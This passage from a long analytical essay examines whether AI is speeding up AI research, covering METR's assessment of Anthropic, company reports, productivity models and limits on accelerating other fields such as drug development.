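| Agents | Different projects, $k = 60$ | Different projects, $k = 890$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 120 | 52 | 112 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 601 |
| 10,000 | 60 | 890 |

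With the narrower range of choices, going from 120 agents to 10,000 adds eight projects. In reality, a few projects are very popular and many others each attract an occasional agent, so new projects would keep appearing slowly. A second attempt at the same project also has some value as a check on the first. Still, the table suggests that a constant duplication penalty $\lambda$, as in Jones's equation, understates the loss from duplication in a workforce of identical copies, because that loss grows with the number of copies.

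To make the draw, an agent divides its field into five to ten options, weights each by how much promising work it contains, and lets a real random number generator choose one. It repeats this within the chosen option until it reaches a single question it could test. Listing the options and taking the favourite didn't clearly help, so the benefit came from the randomness. Agents also had to be persuaded to use the method. In trials with about 5,300 agents, advice worked much better than orders, and retitling the instructions raised the share of GPT-6 Astra agents that followed them from 4 of 20 to 15 of 16.

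Sometimes the draw sends an agent to a project that it considers second-rate, and Fantl couldn't measure the resulting loss. But if another copy is already working on the favourite and a second would add nothing, even a project half as valuable is the better choice. A company running all the agents can avoid this duplication more simply by keeping a list and assigning each project once. OpenAI's staff did something similar when they assigned some groups to prove one answer to the Navier–Stokes problem and others to prove the opposite.

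Assigning topics makes agents' work more varied, but not necessarily better. In *IdeaTaste*'s machine learning systems area, agents using Qwen3.8-27B produced more diverse ideas when they received topics and could read one another's proposals. Idea diversity rose from 32 to 78 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the human papers, but the share of human ideas that the agents matched rose only from 0.95 to 1.49 per cent.

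Letting agents see one another's results can make crowding worse. Maier reports that in controlled trials during the 936-agent experiment, agents that saw each other's scores gathered around an early leader instead of exploring. That may be one reason the studies contained few new ideas. In the agents' largest topic, continual learning (training a model on new material without losing what it knew before), only 20 per cent of their studies introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, compared with 90 per cent of human papers. However, the human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, while the agents' studies had not gone through any such selection. In a separate comparison with ordinary human preprints, AI judges scored the agents' studies only 0.39 points lower on novelty, on a ten-point scale, and two points higher on experimental rigour.

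Human researchers also crowd into the same topics. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They measured how unevenly the field's attention was spread over keywords, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every keyword gets equal attention and close to 1 when a single keyword gets nearly all of it. The coefficient stayed near 0.26 for decades, then rose to 0.33 in the eight years after the Transformer appeared in 2017. Researchers switched subfield 919,000 times, and 54 per cent of those moves were into AI.

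Lu and colleagues argue that each breakthrough uses up the variety of ideas from which the next one has to come. They treat every noun that appears regularly in abstracts as an idea, and count how many are in use. The number rose after the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012 and again after the Transformer, but both times it later fell below the expected ceiling, more sharply after the Transformer. The data on large language models are too recent to show whether the pattern continues. Counting nouns is also a crude measure, since a word can disappear when the field renames a concept or solves a problem.

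Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it may be efficient for a field to converge on whatever works best, but argue that it can do so and still keep pursuing some alternatives. AI researchers could make this easier, because a company can assign a tenth of its copies to unfashionable ideas, and copies have no careers to lose. But the company would also have to give those copies research compute that, by its own best judgement, would do more good elsewhere.

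### Can AI acquire judgement?

People learn research judgement by trying things and seeing what happens, and an AI system could in principle do the same. Experiment design suits this kind of learning because every experiment links a proposal to a result, so a company with thousands of agents collects training examples as a by-product of its research. *TasteVal* suggests that general improvement has already made models much better at this skill without such training, and Jaffe and Sherburn note that companies may not yet be optimising for it directly.

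More thinking may help too. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, its estimated compute multiplier rose by 38 per cent, although the confidence interval includes no gain. The model also read more widely, predicted results in advance and set conditions for stopping a run early, all habits that supervisors try to teach students.

Examples of good problem choice are much scarcer. By *TASTE*'s timetable, its raters spent about 90 hours producing 92 usable pairs, roughly an hour of expert time each, and the results were still only opinions. Greater ability in other areas doesn't reliably bring this kind of judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. That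 is one reviewer's impression, but it fits the November rerun of *TASTE*.

The rapid trend in experiment design is based on less than a year of data, and it can't continue indefinitely in its present form. Four more doublings would raise the multiplier from Opus 5.5's 2.3 to 37, enough to reach the expert's score in 65 minutes instead of 40 hours. If the winning solution needs a two-hour training run, no researcher can reach it more than 20 times as fast as the expert did.

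Jaffe and Sherburn nevertheless used the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, to work out what would follow if the trend held. With the trend included, the share of simulations in which better judgement alone makes AI progress accelerate rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They describe this as a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the choice of problems improves as fast as the design of experiments, and neither *TASTE* nor SnyderBench, Hall and Myers's test, gives much support for that.

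A second calculation, by Jaffe and Sherburn, uses an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. They find that AI progress would sustain itself under most of the plausible values, provided that AI directs every experiment and the laboratory spends nothing on human researchers. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress would sustain itself only under the upper half of those values, and under none of them once experiments take more than about 30 per cent of spending.

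## Has AI research itself sped up?

Calculations like these need figures from inside AI laboratories, which outsiders rarely see. METR obtained some in 2026, when the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published the findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

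METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free tokens but did not pay it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR did not try the unreleased models itself and relied on records of their scores, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

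Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

### The capability index

The main evidence that METR could publish is a measurement on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of successive models rose before and after October 2025. It dated unreleased models by the day most employees could use them. A model can help with research long before the public sees it, so using only release dates would miss part of the trend.

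Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread with new plots of METR's data, gives the new trend as 29 points a year, which puts the old one at about 15.

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on assumptions about how difficulty varies among the benchmark tasks. If the scale spaces the hardest tasks further apart, the newest models gain more points for solving them, and the acceleration looks larger. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on these assumptions, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

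Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

A one-time jump could also be mistaken for a faster trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could be read as showing a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models and otherwise no change of pace. That reading is hard to maintain when the internal models are included, because they keep rising after the jump. But dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data quite well.

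| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Earlier figure from Anthropic, without the latest internal models | about 1.7 |
| A jump at Mythos, then a new slope (dprkay) | 1.63 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 |

All of these figures are above 1, which is fairly good evidence of some acceleration. The evidence for a doubling is much weaker, and METR's case for it relies partly on material it could not publish.

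The index also measures only work that somebody can specify and mark, so a faster rise is evidence of faster AI progress only on tasks of that kind. We don't know whether open-ended research has sped up as much. Anthropic itself wrote in April 2026 that the acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". Jaffe and Sherburn's tests have since shown models improving quickly at designing experiments, but those tests also supply the problem and the score.

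### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A company can improve its models faster without help from AI, most simply by spending more on each training run. METR had Anthropic's training compute figures, so it could check whether compute had begun to grow faster when the scores did. It is confident that faster compute growth doesn't explain the acceleration.

That leaves better algorithms, data and training methods, which could have come from AI or from something else. METR judges that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. It guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent. This estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought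 hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Research compute could still be a cause even if training compute is ruled out. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more chips for their experiments, and calculates that allowing for this brings AI's share below 50 per cent. Ryan Greenblatt's equation, in which labour has an exponent of 0.55, shows roughly why. If labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour supplies 55 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and 55 per cent of METR's 80 per cent is 44 per cent.

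Whether to subtract the effect of the extra chips depends on the question. Anthropic may have bought them because AI had made experiments easier to prepare. If so, AI indirectly caused that part of the speed-up too. A software intelligence explosion assumes a fixed stock of chips, so Tadepalli's lower share is the relevant one for that question.

The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist offers a more mundane explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). Progress at the frontier roughly doubled its pace in mid-to-late 2024, almost entirely because of OpenAI, which had introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI agents with that speed-up, because they were not yet good enough to help. Anthropic's models did not speed up in 2024 but did so by a similar factor in late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, and Anthropic may simply have reached large-scale reasoning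 training a year later.

Epoch AI's analysis of progress since 2023 supports the first half of this. Three of its four measures showed acceleration, and two straight lines described those three best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also fitted individual measures well, though, so the growth rate can't be determined precisely from these data.

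The second half is less certain. Anthropic had already released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so nostalgebraist's explanation works only if the important increase in scale came months later. Anthropic's training records could show whether it did, and METR had seen some of them when it attributed most of the current speed-up to AI.

Outsiders can't repeat that check. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to disclose the removal and to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the answer was not obvious even to METR. METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

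### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to the summary in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI doing that research.

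Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a large speed-up from AI that still fell short of a doubling. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and called a higher figure plausible, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In a second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

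On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The filing shows that the company takes further acceleration seriously, but it adds no measurement to METR's.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

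Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, sounded more impressed in an interview published on 29 November. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the recent gains. His claim, unlike the October report, comes without a measurement. The two are hard to reconcile if they describe the same period and the same kind of progress, but they may not. The interview came several weeks after the report, and a company can release models more often without its index rising faster.

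OpenAI has published the most striking curve. It covers 13 models trained since GPT-3.5 and shows how well each one, before any reinforcement learning, predicts a fixed sample of the company's own code. The measure is log-perplexity, a form of pretraining loss:

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and $N$ is the number of tokens. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability given to the right token used to rise by about 2 per cent a year and now rises by about 17 per cent. Nine months at the new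 rate lower the loss by more than five years at the old one did.

Better reasoning training can't explain this break, because pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. But OpenAI had unusual room to improve. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. If OpenAI repaired its pretraining, applied the backlog of ideas and then moved to larger runs, the loss would have dropped suddenly without much help from AI. gw doesn't claim that this is what happened, but treats it as the default explanation.

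If gw is right, the curve should flatten once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and spare compute, whereas a speed-up driven by AI should last. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects the speed-up to last. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time.

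### Why output rises more than progress

In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October 2026. METR treats this as very loose evidence. The figure is also six times the estimated speed-up in the company's progress, though there are good reasons to expect it to be higher even if the staff are right.

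Code is the easiest output to count. In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024, up from 5.8 times in the first quarter and 2.5 times at the end of 2025. On METR's website, Thomas Kwa (2026) asks how much more research that represents. He treats research as a combination of code and everything else, such as reading, thinking and discussion, and assumes that AI helps only with the code. If people spent a share $s$ of their time on coding before AI, and code output rises by a factor of $M$, then in the simplest model a researcher's total output rises by

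$$U = M^{s}$$

With half the time spent on coding, $U$ is $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8.

This model assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work. Nobody has measured the real value, but Kwa shows it hardly matters here.

| Elasticity between code and other work | Coding speed-up needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's total output |
|---|---|---|---|
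| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

If code is of little use without other work, researchers spend less of their time coding, so only an enormous speed-up could have produced eight times as much code. That speed-up would also have freed a great deal of time for other work. If code can easily replace other work, researchers spend nearly all day coding, and a modest speed-up is enough. The two effects almost cancel out when output rises about eightfold. This is partly luck, because they would not cancel out at a much higher or lower figure.

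Kwa then allows for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, which lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write more lines for the same job. If it writes 1.83 times as many, a rough figure from METR's experiments, the estimate drops to about 2. And because AI makes coding easier, people build things they would never have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams a project's dependencies and a whole statistical analysis redone for a single check. His central estimate is 2.5, and some of his colleagues think the true figure is lower.

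By Greenblatt's equation, if researchers become 2.5 times as productive but have no more compute, software progress becomes only about 1.7 times as fast, because experiments still need chips. Doubling the speed of progress would, by the same equation, take researchers who are 3.5 times as productive.

### Do people know how much AI helps them?

Kwa's calculation assumes that researchers use their time sensibly, and the Slack polls assume that they can judge their own speed. METR tested the second assumption in a trial from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), but the developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

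That result is out of date, because the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI (the confidence interval runs from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the new ones took 4 per cent less (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

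METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to do half their work without AI, particularly since the pay had fallen from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

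A few such omissions can hide a real gain. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take ten hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. AI cuts the total by 16 per cent, from 110 hours to 92. If the developer withholds the tenth task from the trial, the results show no effect.

In an exploratory study, METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven of its own staff and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold, but they cover only the tasks that staff chose to give to AI, not the rest of their work. In a later survey, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately, because someone who uses AI to rush through extra tasks of little importance gains a lot of speed but adds hardly any value.

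Companies' own surveys have been worse evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, because it was small and its questions were too coarse. The company had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

### Does the speed-up compound?

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic. She reasons in the opposite direction from Kwa, starting with the doubling of progress and asking how productive researchers must have become to cause it.

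AI progress comes from better software and larger training runs, and their contributions add up on a logarithmic scale. If each used to contribute one unit a year, and total progress doubles to four units while training compute still contributes one, software has to contribute three, so it must be improving three times as fast. If software had contributed two thirds of the old progress, it would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and research compute hasn't changed, labour has to be multiplied by the square of the software speed-up. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses software speed-ups of 2 to 3, which need 4 to 9 times the labour.

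She raises this to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more work. Ten times the labour here means researchers who do everything ten times as fast, not ten times as many people. She notes that her figure is close to the 12-fold gain in Anthropic's Slack polls.

The squaring makes this inference very sensitive to its starting figure. The table applies her first two steps to METR's range of estimates, assuming that software supplied between half and two thirds of progress before the acceleration and that all of the acceleration came from labour.

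| Speed-up in overall progress | Speed-up in software | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.15 to 1.2 times | 1.3 to 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 2.6 to 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.4 to 2.8 times | 5.5 to 7.8 times |
| 2.9 times | 3.9 to 4.8 times | 15 to 23 times |

Kwa's 2.5 is close to the second row. If his estimate still held in October, it would fit METR's 1.4 from all developers' models better than its 1.9 from Anthropic's models alone. But his estimate was for the second quarter and counted only help with code, and the models have improved since. The polls aren't reliable enough to choose between the two figures, because the developers were so wrong about themselves in 2025.

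Cotra expects researchers to speed up more and more as the models improve, and concludes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A simple version of this extrapolation starts from the past year, when Anthropic's index rose by about 29 points while the pace of progress doubled. If every further 29 points double the pace again, the next 29 take six months, the 29 after that take three, and so on, with all the intervals adding up to no more than a year.

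This is the speed explosion again, with points on an index in place of doublings of computer speed, and it has the same weakness. At the third step, a gain that used to take a year has to happen in six weeks, and a leading training run can take longer than that. Diminishing returns could also stop the pace from doubling each time, since Tadepalli's best estimate of the returns to AI efficiency is only just above 1.

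*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR looked for obstacles and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That counts in Cotra's favour, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding, so outsiders cannot tell how hard METR's test was to pass.

The technologist Ramez Naam expressed the sceptical view in the title of his September 2026 essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* The essay came out two months before METR's report, and sceptics now have to explain the faster rise in Anthropic's scores. The best available explanation combines the late change in training methods that nostalgebraist describes with the extra research compute that Tadepalli describes. On this view, Anthropic moved from one steady rate of progress to a higher one, as OpenAI had done earlier, and will stay there until something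 else changes. Doubling the rate of progress is important, but on this view the faster progress doesn't cause further acceleration.

The data so far don't strongly favour either side. If AI progress were compounding, the slope should have steepened within the past year, but nostalgebraist sees a roughly straight line after the break, based on a few noisy points. On the other hand, the sceptical account gives AI a smaller role than METR did after seeing the internal evidence.

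### Measurements that would help

The two views predict different gains on the index. If Anthropic continues at its present rate, its best model should gain about 15 points between October 2026 and April 2027, compared with 29 in the simple compounding version. This difference may still be hard to detect, because METR's existing data are consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. The tests are also becoming less informative as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter most for AI research are getting harder to measure.

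Even a clearer index would not show why progress had sped up. Epoch AI has proposed tracking research tasks, which comes closer to the cause. A record of who does what in a laboratory, from repairing a failed training run to deciding which project gets the chips, could show whether AI is taking over more of the work and which parts people still do. If Cotra is right, AI's share should grow quickly and eventually include choosing projects. If a change in training methods explains the acceleration, scores could keep rising while the division of work stayed much the same. Google DeepMind's figure of 88 per cent is a crude measure of this kind, and it would be more useful if other companies published theirs and repeated the count every few months.

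The list of tasks would have to stay fixed, or the count would be inflated by work that people do only because AI has made it easy. The count would also have to weight tasks by value, since automating a hundred small repairs could matter less than one good decision about what to try.

Separating labour from compute requires other data. Companies could publish how much computing power they use for experiments as well as for final training runs, which would let others check Tadepalli's correction. They could also run trials on their own staff. METR's trials struggled because volunteers could refuse to work without AI, but an employer can assign tools. A laboratory could choose some research teams at random, restrict them to last year's models for a month with the same chips as everyone else, and compare how much they and the other teams improved a test model. The restricted teams would work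 more slowly for that month, so the more AI helps, the less willing a company will be to run the trial.

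## From AI research to other fields

Line 5 of the argument from speed is the step from faster AI research to faster progress in other fields. It holds only if extra thinking speeds up those fields much as it speeds up AI research. Many AI experiments give a result within minutes, but tests in other fields can take years.

### A century of biology in a decade

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known case for this step in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He imagines a "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He predicts that such systems would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. In his account, most cancer would disappear and people might live twice as long.

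Amodei doesn't think that intelligence is enough by itself. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and intelligence also needs other things to work with. He lists five factors that can limit its value:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and many experiments can't start until earlier ones finish.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
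- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- Laws, ethics and habits restrict what researchers can do.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, for example on how densely engineers can pack transistors.

Kevin Kelly's essay on "thinkism" raised the first two of these in 2008. Amodei replies that intelligence can gradually get around most of the limits, for instance by inventing a test on cells to replace one on live animals.

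His figure of 50 to 100 years comes from a guess about major discoveries. He thinks biologists make about one a year, usually a tool such as genome sequencing or CRISPR gene editing, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. He expects powerful AI to make them at least ten times as often. A few scientists make many of the discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some discoveries could also have come much earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so many teams can work at the same time.

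This evidence is weaker than it looks. CRISPR looks like an obvious opportunity in hindsight, but nobody counts the curiosities that seemed just as promising and led nowhere. Scientists who make several major discoveries may also have had more money and better equipment. The arithmetic leaves some room for error, though. If major discoveries drive half of all progress and become ten times as frequent, while the other half doesn't speed up, biology advances 5.5 times as fast. Ten years would then bring 55 years of progress, which is within Amodei's range.

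Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical about 100 years in one. Both would require progress at least 100 times as fast as today's, but a longer period allows more experiments in sequence. If a treatment needs five successive year-long rounds of experiments, no project can finish in the first year, however many run in parallel, but all of them can finish within five years.

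### Limits outside the AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the main opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but gradual, even if its abilities improve fast. They divide the path from invention to impact into four stages. In an example from Narayanan's slides, language models lead to products such as code editors, then to individuals building simple apps, and finally to wider changes in how people use software.

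Each stage has its own speed limit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, also from 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They doubt that recursive self-improvement will lead to superintelligence, because an AI system doesn't remove the obstacles outside it by improving its own design.

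In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor respond to predictions of a century of progress in a decade. They distinguish producing papers from making scientific progress. Universities reward researchers for publishing, so a tool that makes papers easier to write may increase the number of papers without bringing more breakthroughs.

Amodei had already answered views of this kind in his essay. He finds it implausible that data and society limit progress so tightly that better-than-human intelligence would add little. The AI he has in mind would do a biologist's whole job, including designing experiments and directing the robots or people who run them, so it could produce better data as well as analyse it. He also argues that medicine has an unusually good record of adopting new treatments, because doctors generally use new drugs once they are available.

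Both sides accept that AI faces outside limits, but they disagree about how far it can change them. For example, a better language model doesn't make mice age faster, but it might help invent a test that doesn't need mice. Regulators would still have to accept the new test, and Amodei offers less evidence about how fast institutions change than about how fast scientists make discoveries.

The two sides also use history differently. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman compares the current predictions with the productivity paradox, the long delay before computers visibly affected economic statistics. Blekhman quotes Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold and described it as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". Biology did not advance by anything like a billion years as a result, so the figure measures effort on one task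 and is a poor measure of progress. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that a slow start doesn't prove that AI will follow the path of earlier technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 claim that AI developers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement now looks doubtful. A year later, METR concluded that AI probably explained most of a speed-up at Anthropic. Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument doesn't depend on that claim, because it is about what happens after AI improves.

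### How quickly a field can test its ideas

The argument from speed is strongest where tests are fast, cheap and informative. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate takes almost no resources, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

The table gives rough examples. The third column assumes that every test starts as soon as the last one ends.

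| Test | Time | Rounds possible in a year | What the result tells a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a formal proof | 10 seconds | 3 million | Whether the proof is correct |
| Training a small AI model | 30 minutes | 17,500 | How the method works at small scale |
| Measuring a batch of 30 catalysts | 2 hours | 4,400 | How well each works in the laboratory |
| Growing cells with a drug | 1 week | 52 | How the drug affects those cells |
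| Leading AI training run | 3 months | 4 | How good the full-size model is |
| Animal study | 3 months | 4 | How the drug affects that species |
| Full set of human trials | 7 years | 0.14 | Whether the drug is safe and helps patients |

AI research appears twice in this table because its small experiments take minutes, while its largest take as long as an animal study. Mathematics has no comparable delay, as the Navier–Stokes proof illustrates.

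Mathematicians still have to understand the results. Thang Luong, who led work on one of Google DeepMind's mathematical agents, expects "proof indigestion" as AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them, according to the company's *Conjecture Machines* (2026). The backlog slows human understanding more than it slows the AI, which can build on a formally checked proof without waiting for people to review it.

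An uninformative test can be as serious a problem as a slow one. Suppose one in ten drug candidates works in people, and a test on cells passes 80 per cent of the good candidates and 30 per cent of the bad ones. A candidate that passes then has a 23 per cent chance of working, up from 10 per cent. If the bad candidates pass because those cells differ from a human body, researchers need a different test, and developing one takes more experiments.

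### Which parts of drug development could go faster

As of July 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had not approved any drug discovered by AI, according to Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026). This is weak evidence against AI, because a drug that AI discovered in 2022 would probably still be in trials.

IntuitionLabs (2025), which sells AI software to drug companies, estimates that finding a promising compound takes about three to six years. McKinsey's *Fast to first-in-human* covers the steps before the first human trial. Trials then have three phases, which test safety in a few people, look for signs of benefit, and measure the benefit in large groups. Another IntuitionLabs guide estimates that the three phases take six to eight years in total.

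| Stage | Usual time | Possible saving |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a promising compound | 3–6 years | AI could design and rank compounds, leaving fewer to make and test |
| Choosing a candidate and preparing for trials | 21–26 months | Better planning can cut this to 12–15 months |
| Human trials | 6–8 years | Faster recruitment, choice of sites and paperwork could save up to 14 months |

The last saving comes from broker research cited by AlphaSense, a market research company. AlphaSense also quotes Paul Agapow, a former data science director at the drug company GSK, who points out that a patient "doesn't metabolize a drug any faster" when researchers have more chips.

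At the midpoint of each range, the whole process takes about 13.5 years. If AI found the compound instantly and every other saving in the table came true, it would still take about seven years, nearly all of them spent on trials. This is another case of Amdahl's law, because the trials keep the process from becoming even twice as fast.

Better drugs would shorten trials further. Amodei argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need large studies to detect the benefit. A standard approximation for the number of patients in each of two groups is

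$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the drug's effect in standard deviations. A trial of this size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual standard of evidence. For an effect of 0.2, it needs about 800 patients in total, which takes 40 months at 20 recruits a month. If the drug works twice as well, 200 patients are enough, and recruitment takes ten months.

Some of the waiting would remain. A trial that measures five-year survival needs five years of follow-up, however well the drug works. A company also has to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand.

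Amodei's best example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months. He thinks two months would have been possible. But trials could quickly show that the vaccines worked, because they were very effective and many people were catching the disease. Alzheimer's disease develops over years, so trials of even an excellent preventive drug would take much longer to show that it worked.

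AI could also help by better predicting which drugs will work, even if trials took just as long. About 90 per cent of drugs fail in development. Raising the success rate from one in ten to three in ten would triple the number of drugs produced by the same number of trials. Sceptics cited by Axios doubt that AI will achieve this, because it may optimise a compound without capturing how differently people respond to it. The failure rate itself suggests that the cell and animal tests drugs must pass before human trials are poor guides to the results in people. A much better substitute for the human body would raise the success rate and might eventually make some trials unnecessary, but companies would first have to compare its predictions with the results of real trials.

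### More ideas than experiments

In September 2026, Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech published a study of how AI is changing scientists' work. According to Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, the study covered 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, 2,690 specialised AI models and a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. The researchers reported saving about seven hours a week.

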